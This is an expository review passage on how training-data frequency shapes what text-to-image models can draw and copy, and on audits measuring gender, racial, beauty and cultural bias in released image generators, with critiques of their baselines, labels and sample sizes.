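Human ratings would avoid this problem, but the ratings that Udandarao and colleagues took from an existing benchmark showed inconsistent trends, so they ran a small study of their own. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate portraits of 360 public figures whose names appeared at varying frequencies in its training captions. Six volunteers compared the portraits with reference photographs and judged whether each showed the right person ("yes", "somewhat" or "no"). Their scores also rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in frequency.

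Frequency is especially likely to matter for faces, though. A model can infer almost nothing about a person's appearance from their name, so it needs pictures of that person in its training data to draw them accurately. It could get much of a red-necked grebe's appearance right using pictures of other grebes and the word "red-necked".

Two further tests counted against other explanations. The trend persisted after removing the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and it also appeared in a dataset made entirely of generated pictures and captions. But both tests used CLIP models, so the evidence for text-to-image models remains a correlation. Common things may also be easier to draw, appear in clearer photographs and have better captions.

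### Testing the rarest concepts

Udandarao and colleagues then built "Let It Wag!", a test of 290 of the rarest concepts on their list, including eggnog, the wormsnake and several aircraft models. The concepts had a median count of 97.5, close to the lute's in the example, and a mean of about 1,100 because a few were much more common.

CLIP models recognised these rare concepts less accurately than the ordinary objects in ImageNet, a standard test, though the gap was smaller for larger models. The smallest CLIP model trained on LAION-2B scored 67% on ImageNet and 42% on the rare concepts, while the largest scored 80% and 64%.

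The team generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. The models often drew the wrong bird, confused one aircraft with another, or failed to draw anything like an ocarina, a small wind instrument. To measure these errors, the team compared generated pictures of 25 rare and 25 frequent concepts with a collection of real photographs, and checked whether the most similar photograph showed the right concept. The match was correct less often for rare concepts than for frequent ones, by 13 percentage points for Stable Diffusion XL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal.

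Similarity between concepts, rather than the generators, may explain part of that gap. Many of the rare concepts are species or aircraft that look so alike that even a real photograph of one might match a photograph of another. Repeating the test with real photographs in place of the generated images would show how much of the gap remains.

### Who does what to whom

A model that has seen many dogs and balls may still fail to draw a ball chasing a dog. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2023) studied such prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Lovering and Pavlick ran a grammar parser over about 1.3 billion LAION captions and counted who did what to whom. The parser found a subject, verb and object in only 10% of the captions, since many are fragments such as "homes with wrap around porches".

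From these counts, Lovering and Pavlick chose 769 relations that somebody could draw. The model drew one picture for each, and five people rated how well the picture matched the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Lovering and Pavlick then estimated how the rating changed when one count grew tenfold and the others stayed the same. The table gives the main effects for the prompt "a dog chasing a ball"; those marked † could easily be due to chance.

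| What is ten times as common in the captions | Flipped relation never seen | Requested relation never seen | Both seen, requested one more common | Both seen, flipped one more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog chasing a ball (as requested) | +0.31 | – | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| A ball chasing a dog (flipped) | – | −0.06† | −0.40 | −0.11† |
| A ball doing something else | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
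| Something else happening to a dog | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.04† |

The most consistent result, shown in the top row, is that pictures matched the prompt better when the requested relation was more common. The model succeeded on 18 of the 26 relations that had more than 100 examples and no flipped version in the data. In this group, the relation's frequency correlated with the ratings at 0.42, so frequency alone accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

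Lovering and Pavlick found that, for relations the model had never seen, it made no clear difference how often the data contained the same relation with subject and object swapped. They had expected "a horse riding an astronaut" to fail because captions describe astronauts riding horses. The words' usual roles predicted the ratings better. A ball, for example, is often the object of a verb in captions and rarely the subject. When the data contained both versions, pictures were also worse if the prompt's grammatical object was often a subject elsewhere, but this effect reversed for relations that the data lacked entirely.

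The model also failed differently on rare and common relations. For the rarest, it often drew only one of the two participants. For common ones, it usually drew the subject and often the object, but showed them in a more familiar activity than the one requested.

The estimates are rough, since 36 of 100 hand-checked captions in which the parser had found a relation didn't contain one. The significance tests also treated five ratings of the same picture as separate observations, which makes the effects look more certain than they are. Relations that are rare in captions also tend to be odd in real life, which may itself make them hard to depict and judge. An artist might struggle to show a ball chasing a dog, and five viewers might disagree about whether the artist had succeeded.

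### How many pictures imitation takes

Instead of a trend, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for a minimum: the number of training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They define imitation as producing a recognisable likeness from varied prompts, which is different from copying a particular training picture. The ideal experiment would train many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person. They estimated its cost at 10 million dollars for a single concept with 100,000 pictures, so they compared different people and artists within finished models instead:

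1. They chose four sets of 400 concepts: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles.
2. For each concept, they searched the captions for the name and used a recognition model to discard pictures that didn't show the person or style. Only about 60% of the pictures with a matching caption did.
3. They generated 1,000 pictures per concept, using five prompts, and scored how closely these resembled the training pictures.
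4. They sorted the concepts by count and used an algorithm to find the first point at which the average score changed sharply.

| Set | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise the range as 200 to 600 pictures and conclude that models can't imitate concepts with fewer than 200. Their own results are below 200 for three of the eight combinations in the table.

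People largely agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below. Their judgements of whether the model could imitate each celebrity matched the threshold's predictions 82.5% of the time. For art styles, one expert agreed with the predictions on 19 of 20 styles (95%).

Some of the exceptions were counting errors. The model imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton fairly well with only 172 pictures under that name, but it had another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". The model imitated some other people poorly even though it had many pictures of them. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training pictures but is alone in only six, which gives the model little evidence of which face belongs to the name. Politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did, which may be why their threshold was lower.

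There is probably no sharp threshold. An algorithm designed to find jumps can report one even on a curve that rises smoothly, and Udandarao and colleagues found a gradual rise. The numbers are more useful as a rough guide to where likenesses start to be recognisable.

These thresholds help show whether the number of examples of a concept matters more than their share of the data, which the experiments on coloured shapes left open. In those experiments, accuracy collapsed once a concept fell below about 1% of the data, but 364 pictures are less than 0.00002% of LAION-2B. For faces and styles, at least, the number of examples seems to matter far more than their share. The thresholds are higher for Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose examples Verma and colleagues counted in the larger LAION-5B. They suspect the cause is the model's different text encoder, though the larger dataset could suggest that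 share matters too. The counts may also be too high, since Lovering and Pavlick describe this model's training data as only those LAION pictures with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5.

### Does the model enlarge the skew?

Researchers can also use counts to test for bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did this for 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each occupation, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation's name. They used CLIP to classify perceived gender in every image that showed a single face, and discarded uncertain cases.

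They measured amplification as

*A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|*

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. The formula compares how far each is from an even split. In their example, women make up 25% of engineers in training and 10% in the generated pictures, so *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points. A negative result means that the model reduced the imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations that leaned towards men in one set of pictures and towards women in the other.

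The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification. But the result depended on which training pictures they used for the comparison:

| Captions of the training pictures | Average amplification | Range across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 to 17.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 to 13.58 |
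| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 3.59 to 12.62 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 to 8.72 |

Gender words in captions matter because people tend to mention what they find unusual. Captions gave the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training pictures but only 30% of the male ones. If 20 out of 100 pictures of mechanics showed women, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men would have captions that say just "mechanic". Women would then make up only about 10% of the pictures from which the model learns what a "mechanic" with no stated gender looks like. A model that reproduced those pictures faithfully would seem to have halved the share of women.

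Choosing training captions similar to the prompt removes other mismatches. In LAION, a "president" may run a company or a basketball team, while the model responds to "a photo of the face of a president" with images of heads of state, often American ones. We learn little about how the model used its training data by comparing these two groups.

The remaining 4.35 points were spread unevenly across the prompts. The remainder was small enough to be chance for "A photo of the face of" and "A photo of a … smiling", but too large for "A portrait photo of" and "A photo of a … at work". Changing the wording could even reverse the gender skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

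Seshadri and colleagues then used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removed the mismatch entirely. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average is low partly because many of the captions state the gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time. Among captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, still more than chance would explain. The remaining amplification could come from guidance or from associations in CLIP's text encoder, whose training data is not public.

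A user who types "an engineer" still gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures of engineers contain, but most of the difference comes from how people write captions and prompts. Much less comes from the network amplifying the imbalance in its training data.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, compared the dataset with generated pictures for over 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Their software detected people throughout the dataset and labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million. For each category, they calculated the share of women in training pictures that showed only women or only men, and compared it with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit gave an *R²* of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4.

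They describe this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. More exactly, differences in the data account for a little under two-thirds of the variation between categories in the pictures. This is good evidence that skews carry over from the data to the pictures, but it doesn't show how strongly. If a model doubled every category's distance from an even split, the points would still lie on a straight line and *R²* would be 1. Girrbach and colleagues also kept captions with gender words, so the captioning habit that Seshadri and colleagues found could explain some of the remaining variation.

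Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions in each category came with pictures of people who weren't white. They found large skews in the data, however. Among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, for example, the share of people labelled as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. These counts don't show whether Stable Diffusion reproduces that association.

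### Pictures that come back almost whole

Too many copies of a picture in the training data can cause the opposite problem from too few examples. If a product photograph is heavily duplicated, a prompt that repeats its caption may return almost the same photograph, whatever the seed.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) distinguishes verbatim copying of a whole picture from template copying, in which the model keeps a fixed layout but varies some of the details. It measures copying with SSCD, which scores how similar a generated picture is to the training picture with the same caption, and treats scores above 0.7 as strong copying. Verbatim copying is much rarer in newer models trained on de-duplicated data, so the study tests Stable Diffusion 1.4 for both kinds and Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for templates. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports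 from earlier work that copying also depends on dataset size and model capacity, and that partial copies are harder to detect than whole ones.

Newer models copy less, which fits the idea that duplicates cause copying, although those models differ in other ways too. The decline also leaves researchers with few copies to study. Like several earlier studies, *Finding DoRI* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 prompts already known to produce copies. It explains that comparable work on other models isn't currently possible.

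Duplicates also affect the counts in this section. When researchers removed exact copies, near copies and pictures with very similar content from LAION-400M, about half of the dataset remained. A concept with 100 pictures may therefore have far fewer distinct ones. Udandarao and colleagues found a similar trend for a CLIP model trained on the reduced dataset, so the trend doesn't seem to come from duplicates.

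Removing duplicates may not prevent all copying. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings of symbols. Fixed rules set how parts combined into each string, much as parts make up objects and objects make up a picture. Every string was unique, but some parts were more common than others. The models began to reproduce strings made of common parts before those with rare parts. The team found the same order in models trained on pictures.

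Before the models copied whole strings, they were already repeating parts of them too often. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared the share of generated parts that occurred in the training data with the share expected from a model that had learned only the rules:

*λ = (P_model − P_fair) / (1 − P_fair)*

If 40% of the parts would match by chance and 70% do, *λ* is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, as if the model had copied half its parts and made up the rest. A developer who stops training early to avoid whole copies may therefore get a model that overuses common parts. The team links this overuse to the blandness people call "slop".

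These results disagree with several studies of language models, which found that the models copied rare or unusual texts disproportionately often. For text-to-image models, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Carlini and others that duplicated pictures were easier to extract, but that duplication didn't explain every copy. On this account, a product photograph with a plain white background and a standard pose might be more likely to be copied than an unusual one, even if each appears only once in the data.

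## Audits of released systems

Researchers can't count the training pictures behind OpenAI's GPT Image or Google's Nano Banana, but they can generate thousands of pictures with both. Audits use such pictures to look for distortions. Most have four steps:

1. The auditors write underspecified prompts, which they usually call neutral, such as "A person who works as a lawyer".
2. They generate many pictures from each prompt, usually with the system's default settings.
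3. People or a judge model label what each picture shows.
4. The auditors compare the shares with a baseline.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, audited Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell in this way. Their 150 prompts named a job, a US place or a surname, and each model drew 100 pictures per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures, sorted the people shown into racial and ethnic groups. The team then measured the total variation distance between the pictures and the US census:

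*TVD = ½ · Σ |p_r − q_r|*

Here *p_r* is the share of group *r* in the pictures and *q_r* is its share in the census. If 90% of the pictures for a job show white people and 10% show Black people, while the workforce is 70% white and 30% Black, the distance is 0.2. For the shares to match, one-fifth of all the pictures would have to change from showing a white person to showing a Black person.

The average distance was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. Even a perfectly matched model would have a distance of about 0.06 by chance, given 100 pictures per prompt and a population as mixed as that of the United States. Imagen 4 Fast drew the fewest Black people, 172 in about 15,000 pictures. Its pictures showed a smaller share of Black people than the census did for every prompt where the census share was above 5%.

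### Pictures of people

Three audits from 2023 established the method. Bianchi and others found that pictures generated from prompts about jobs and character traits exaggerated gender and racial disparities, and that asking for the opposite of a stereotype had limited effect. Luccioni and others generated 30 pictures for each of 146 prompts and found that the results resembled US labour statistics but underrepresented marginalised groups. Naik and Nushi also found large biases in pictures generated from prompts about jobs, and found that more specific prompts could reduce them.

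Porikli and Porikli extended the method to 160 topics, including emotions, family life and places. They generated 16,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, using the same prompts as for their 8,000 search results. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, Latino people made up 3% of those in high-income roles and 32% of those in low-income roles. Flux-1 had a much smaller racial difference between the two kinds of role, but only because it generated mostly white people for both (96% and 88%). Reporting only the difference would make this look like progress. Some of the study's figures are uncertain. For example, women make up 77% of Stable Diffusion's hospital patients in the text but 66% in the table.

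In January 2026, Balestri tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana model) for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. He used four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, added "photorealistic" to each, and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each system. The table gives the share of men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
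| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four prompts | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two systems had opposite gender defaults but almost the same racial default. Labelling software classified 97% of the people in GPT Image's pictures and 96% of those in Gemini's as white. It classified no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

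*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested Midjourney 6.1 and four other models with English and German prompts for 151 jobs. More than 55% of Midjourney's faces were male in both languages, and 70% of its faces from English prompts were white. DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, drew about as many women as men, and 43% of its faces were white.

Results for newer systems depend heavily on the prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used scenes that tend to evoke a stereotype, such as a mover helping with a relocation. A judge model rated each picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2. These averages don't describe ordinary use, because the benchmark kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes for which another model, Qwen-Image, had leaned towards the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 1.9 on all the scenes and 3.2 on those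 kept.

Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and jobs. If it refused the prompts most likely to produce a stereotype, its average is better than it would have been without refusals. But the missing pictures would have had to average about 4.7 out of 5 for its overall average to equal GPT Image 2's, so refusals probably don't explain the whole difference.

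*EmergencyBias* (2026) compared seven models on emergency scenes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) had the lowest bias score, 17.6, compared with 24.6 for GPT Image 1.5 and 37.1 for the open model Qwen-Image-2512. The models differed most on gender. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found more bias with Korean prompts than with English ones, and more in storyboards and comics than in photographs, a difference that an audit requesting only portraits would miss. Depending on format and language, 18% to 49% of GPT Image 2's pictures implied a biased answer to a question about the scene.

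Image models can distort how people look as well as how many people of each group appear. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 51,300 faces from 27 systems with 89,435 photographs. The prompts gave a job, a sex and a racial, ethnic or national group, but never mentioned looks. The team scored both sets of images with software trained to predict people's ratings of attractiveness, and 24 of the systems scored significantly higher than the photographs on both main measures.

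Newer models had a smaller lead over the photographs in attractiveness by the software's scores, but not consistently by human ratings. In the software's scores, Midjourney's lead fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, and OpenAI's fell from 1.15 with GPT Image 1.5 to 0.65 with GPT Image 2. When 550 people rated a sample of the faces on a seven-point scale, Midjourney's lead rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points and OpenAI's fell only slightly, from 2.06 to 1.81. The human ratings are better evidence of how attractive people find the faces, because the software's scores correlated only moderately with them (0.48 to 0.61).

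The software also gave generated white faces higher scores than generated Black ones. Because the software itself might score white faces higher, Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs. On one measure, the gap was 0.61 standard deviations for generated faces and 0.23 for photographs, so bias in the software could explain part of the gap in generated faces, but probably not all of it.

### Bias measured on ordinary objects

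Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, took a broader view of bias. They tested 103 openly available models released between August 2022 and December 2024, asking each for three pictures of each of 100 random objects. They used three measures:

- **Distribution bias** concerns objects that appear without being in the prompt. The team sorts them by frequency, rescales the counts to run from 1 to 0, and takes the area under the curve. A small area means that a few objects dominate, which counts as more bias.
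- **Hallucination** is one minus the overlap between the objects in the prompt and those in an automatic description of the picture. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture adds a bowl, two of three objects match and the score is 0.33.
- **Miss rate** is the share of pictures in which a classifier doesn't find the requested object.

A combined score adds the logarithms of the three measures, and lower values mean less bias. General-purpose "foundation" models averaged −1.60, and models specialised in anime averaged −1.15. Many of the specialised models repeatedly produced particular characters or styles whatever the prompt, which their makers may have intended.

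Vice and colleagues conclude that foundation models are becoming less biased. The main Stable Diffusion releases support this, with scores falling from −1.64 for version 1.4 to −1.69 for version 2.1 and −1.77 for version 3.5 Large (lower scores mean less bias). But Stable Diffusion XL, released between versions 2.1 and 3.5, scored −1.45, and its faster variant, SDXL-Turbo, scored −1.29, both worse than version 1.4. The team classed Stable Diffusion XL as a photorealism model and so left its score out of the foundation trend.

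The improvement is also weak evidence about stereotypes, since the prompts asked for objects. A model could draw every engineer as a man and still score well. A wider variety of unrequested objects also improves the distribution score but worsens the hallucination score.

### Countries and languages

Basu and others (2023) showed people in 27 countries generated pictures of everyday things, such as houses, to learn whose surroundings they resembled. When the prompt named no country, the pictures looked most like surroundings in the United States. Researchers using DIG In, a set of measures from the same year, found that pictures of objects were less realistic and less varied for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. Two later benchmarks are CUBE, which tests models' cultural knowledge, and MAGBIG, which tests how they respond to job prompts in different languages.

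The American default persists in newer open models. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) covers six countries and five of these models, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The study sorted each model's pictures into visual clusters and compared how two countries' pictures were spread across them, with a score near 1 meaning a similar spread. Pictures from prompts that named no country scored 0.89 when compared with pictures of the United States, the same score as China compared with Korea and close to the 0.86 for Kenya and Nigeria.

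Naming a country in a prompt can produce exaggerated images of its culture. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists details that models overused in scenes of social activities. The models added swimwear, favelas and too many flags to Brazilian celebrations; pagoda roofs, silk robes and red lanterns to Chinese celebrations; and Renaissance paintings and wine bottles to scenes of people eating in Italy.

The language of the prompt matters even when no country appears in it. Klassert and colleagues give the share of white faces in their pictures of people at work:

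| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

They also report that gender was mostly more balanced in German. In construction and maintenance jobs, for example, men's share across the models fell from 86% in English to 70% in German. But some German prompts use the feminine form of the job title, such as *Buchhalterin* (female accountant), which explicitly specifies a woman. Those prompts could account for much of the change if the totals include them. With the plain job title, which is masculine in German, over 80% of Playground's faces were male, compared with about 70% in English.

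When a prompt in one language names a culture associated with another, the two can compete. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested this with 171 cultural identities, 14 languages and seven models. They turned each picture into a list of numbers, *e*, and computed

*SoS = cos(e, average for the named identity) − cos(e, average for the prompt's language)*

where cos measures how similar two such lists are. A negative score means that the picture looks more like other pictures from prompts in that language than like other pictures of the named identity. A Hindi prompt for a Swedish man might, for example, produce a man who looks Indian. Six of the seven models had negative average scores. The exception was AltDiffusion, a model built for several languages. The averages were all close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.05, but every model except one leaned strongly towards the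 language in at least two of the 14 languages. When three people judged 450 of the pictures, the score agreed with their majority verdict 74% of the time.

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the opposite behaviour as a fault. In its tests, a Portuguese prompt for "a traditional building" should produce a building that looks Portuguese, and a generic or English-looking one counts as a failure. The two standards are compatible, because Holtermann and colleagues' prompts name a culture and these prompts don't. But a developer who made a model respond more strongly to the prompt's language could improve its result on Shi and colleagues' test and worsen it on Holtermann and colleagues' test. By Shi and colleagues' standard, the extra white faces from German prompts might be correct, if a German prompt implies a scene in Germany.

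### Missing knowledge or a stereotyped default

As in the experiments with coloured shapes, a model that draws a festival wrongly may lack usable information about it, or may have the information but draw something more familiar unless the prompt is very explicit.

Several failures seem to come from missing knowledge. Testers in India working on *Going PLACES* (2026) asked a model for an image of Onam, a harvest festival, and got people mourning a death. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers requested Indian objects by their local names, spelled in Roman letters, with prompts such as "A photo of a Chundan Vallam" (a long racing boat from Kerala). Many of the pictures had little to do with the objects requested.

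Neither example is conclusive. The boat may appear in the training data under another spelling or with a caption in Malayalam, and the model might then draw it correctly from a description. The testers for *Going PLACES* also got generic people when they asked for the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar. Photographs of him are plentiful on the web, so the cause could be a safety rule against depicting real people.

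Shi and colleagues argue that models often have cultural knowledge they don't use. They generated pictures with two multilingual models and had judge models pick the culture from 15 options or answer "unrecognisable". When they added explicit cues such as "Chinese clothes" to the prompts, the judges were right more often, 44% of the time for AltDiffusion and 36% for PEA-Diffusion. Switching off a small group of units in PEA-Diffusion that responded to such cues cut accuracy to 8%, close to chance, while switching off the same number of random units cut it only to 33%. So the models hold some cultural information that plain nouns don't bring out. But the judges still failed to identify the culture in more than half of the pictures with explicit cues, so the models may also lack much of the knowledge.

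Dai and colleagues provide a way to tell the two apart for stereotypes. Each scene has a neutral prompt, one for the stereotype and one for its opposite. They generated three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image and grouped the scenes by how many of the pictures from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures with the stereotype | Stereotype drawn on request | Opposite drawn on request | Stereotype drawn when the opposite was requested |
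|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | About 38% | About 38% | 2.8% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 81% | About 53% | – |
| All 3 | 97% | 54% | 31% |

In scenes without a default, requests for either attribute failed equally often, and most failed pictures showed neither. Qwen-Image may be unable to draw these attributes, or they may be impossible to see. In scenes with a strong default, about two-thirds of the failed requests for its opposite produced the stereotype. When the prompt was for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture showed a man. Qwen-Image can draw women, so missing knowledge can't explain this failure.

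### The same pictures against different baselines

The choice of baseline can change the size of a distortion or even reverse the verdict, as these three cases show.

| Pictures | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, places described as rich, beautiful or peaceful: 99% Western | Equal shares for four world regions (25%) | 74 points too Western |
| The same pictures | Google Image Search (62%) | 37 points too Western |
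| Five models, German prompts for technical jobs: 66% men | Equal shares (50%) | 16 points too male |
| The same pictures | German employment statistics | Less male than the workforce, except for Playground v2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, all of Mucher and colleagues' prompts | US census | The worst match of three models |
| The same pictures | World population | Probably a better match, since the model drew many Asian people |

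Auditors who compare images with official statistics, which seem the most objective benchmark, still have to choose a country. The statistical categories also rarely match those in the audit. Klassert and colleagues had to fit 151 jobs into the broad sectors used by Germany's employment agency. A set of pictures can also match the statistics and still repeat an injustice. Mucher and colleagues point out that 5% of US lawyers are Black, and leave it to schools and other institutions to decide whether pictures of lawyers should reflect that figure or a more equal future.

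Auditors who use image search compare a model with other pictures instead of with the population. This can show whether the model's pictures are less varied than the web's, as they clearly were for places. But search results have their own biases. Porikli and Porikli found that Google's pictures also skewed towards men for negative actions, traits and emotions, so a model that matched them would have the same skew. A search company can also change its ranking at any time.

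Equal shares are a convenient baseline for comparing models because they require no outside data, but they are a poor standard of accuracy for many subjects. For example, far fewer than half of midwives are men, and far fewer than a quarter of the world's pagodas are in Western countries.

### What labels based on appearance leave out

Auditors can label only how a generated person looks, because that person has no gender identity, ancestry or census record. Labeling by appearance loses several kinds of information.

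Some groups vary widely in appearance, which can make them hard to label from pictures. Mucher and colleagues had two people label 300 pictures and compared their labels with Gemini's. Agreement was good overall, with a kappa of 0.79 between the two people and 0.72 between people and Gemini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the Hispanic category, kappa was only 0.46. Gemini labelled as Hispanic many people whom the human labellers considered white. A finding that a model draws too many or too few Hispanic people may therefore depend mostly on the labeller. Mucher and colleagues also combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders into "other", so their audit can't detect whether either group is missing.

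Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories but has other problems. In Balestri's audit, women's skin measured darker than men's, which he attributes partly to blush and warm make-up. Skin tone can also be inconsistent with race labels. In 5.8% of Gemini's pictures of "an individual", the skin was the second-darkest of six types, yet the software labelled nobody in them as Black. But measuring skin tone can reveal differences within a racial category. Among people whom Mucher and colleagues' software labelled as Black, average skin lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 32 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 50 for Imagen 4 Fast.

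Gender labels are usually binary, so audits that use them can't measure how models depict non-binary people. Other traits may not be visible in a picture. In Dai and colleagues' tests, judge models answered "neither" for 87% to 96% of neutral pictures when asked about disability, and for over 90% when asked about sexual orientation. A low rate in these categories therefore doesn't mean that the image model avoids stereotypes. Results also depend on the judge model. One judge found the stereotype in 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures and another in 37%, mainly because the second answered "neither" more often.

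Labelling mistakes do the most damage to estimates of small groups. Suppose that women appear in 2% of a model's pictures and that the software mislabels 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women. The measured share of women will be

*0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%*

which is more than three times the true figure. Auditors can correct for this if they know the error rates, but software that performs well on photographs may make different mistakes on generated faces.

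### How many pictures, and how many prompts

Suppose that 9 out of 10 pictures of an engineer show men. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true share of men runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower limit, a model would still produce nine or more men in one batch out of 40:

*10 × 0.555⁹ × 0.445 + 0.555¹⁰ ≈ 0.025*

If 450 out of 500 pictures show men, the share is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. Ten pictures are enough to suggest that the model favours men, but not to show whether it does so slightly or almost always, or whether a new version has improved from 90% to 75%.

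Small samples can also make a fair model look biased. Klassert and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt and scored gender bias as the average distance between the share of women and 50%. With four pictures per set, a model that chose each person's gender at random, with equal odds, would still score about 19 points. DALL-E 3 scored 19.5, so if each share came from only four pictures, it may have had no gender bias that this test could detect. In Porikli and Porikli's tables, nearly all of Flux-1's percentages for emotions, families and ideologies are multiples of five, which suggests that some of them are based on about 20 pictures.

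An audit that makes many comparisons can also find some differences by chance. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 pictures for each of 30 jobs and tested whether each model's results differed significantly from equal shares. With 120 tests and the usual threshold of 5%, about six results would be significant even if all four models were fair. The study's strongest results, such as the mostly male chief executives and pilots from three of the models, are unlikely to be due to chance, but a weak result for a single job could be.

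Adding pictures doesn't make up for using too few prompts. In Balestri's 1,600 pictures from GPT Image 1.5, the share of men was 70.6%, with a sampling error of about two points either way. But the share ranged from 27.5% to 99.2% across four prompts that mean almost the same thing. If we treat those prompts as a random sample of ways to ask for a person, the standard error of the average is about 16 points. Another auditor with four other phrasings could easily find a small majority of women. For a general claim about a system, 40 prompts with 40 pictures each would be more informative than four prompts with 400.

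### When the training data is secret

Audits can show that a system's pictures are distorted, but they give little evidence of why. Balestri suggests that Gemini generated so many women because Google had overcorrected for male-dominated data, and that GPT Image generated more men because its output stayed closer to what appears on the web. Both explanations are plausible, but Gemini's pictures would look the same if Google's training data contained more portraits of women.

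Alvero and colleagues note that successive releases differ at once in training data, filtering, design and tuning to users' preferences, so they could not identify which change had narrowed the gap in the software's attractiveness scores. Sampler settings can also shift the proportions, and companies rarely disclose these settings. Some systems also rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image, which Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, identify as a separate source of stereotypes.

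Outside auditors also cannot tell whether such a system amplifies a bias, because they would need a count of comparable training pictures, like those researchers have made for LAION. The companies could publish such counts without releasing the pictures. If OpenAI published the share of men among training pictures with captions such as "a person" or "someone", outsiders could check whether the large difference between those two prompts was already in the data.

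## What users and affected communities report

Auditors measure the properties they choose to label, such as perceived gender or skin tone. People who use image models, or who belong to the groups pictured, can notice errors that auditors didn't think to list. For example, a representative of a Kenyan disability organisation reviewed a generated picture of a person of short stature at a blackboard. She objected that anyone standing on the stool could easily fall off, a problem that software checking only for the presence of a stool would have missed.

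One person's report is good evidence that an error can occur, but it doesn't show how often. People's explanations of the cause are usually guesses.

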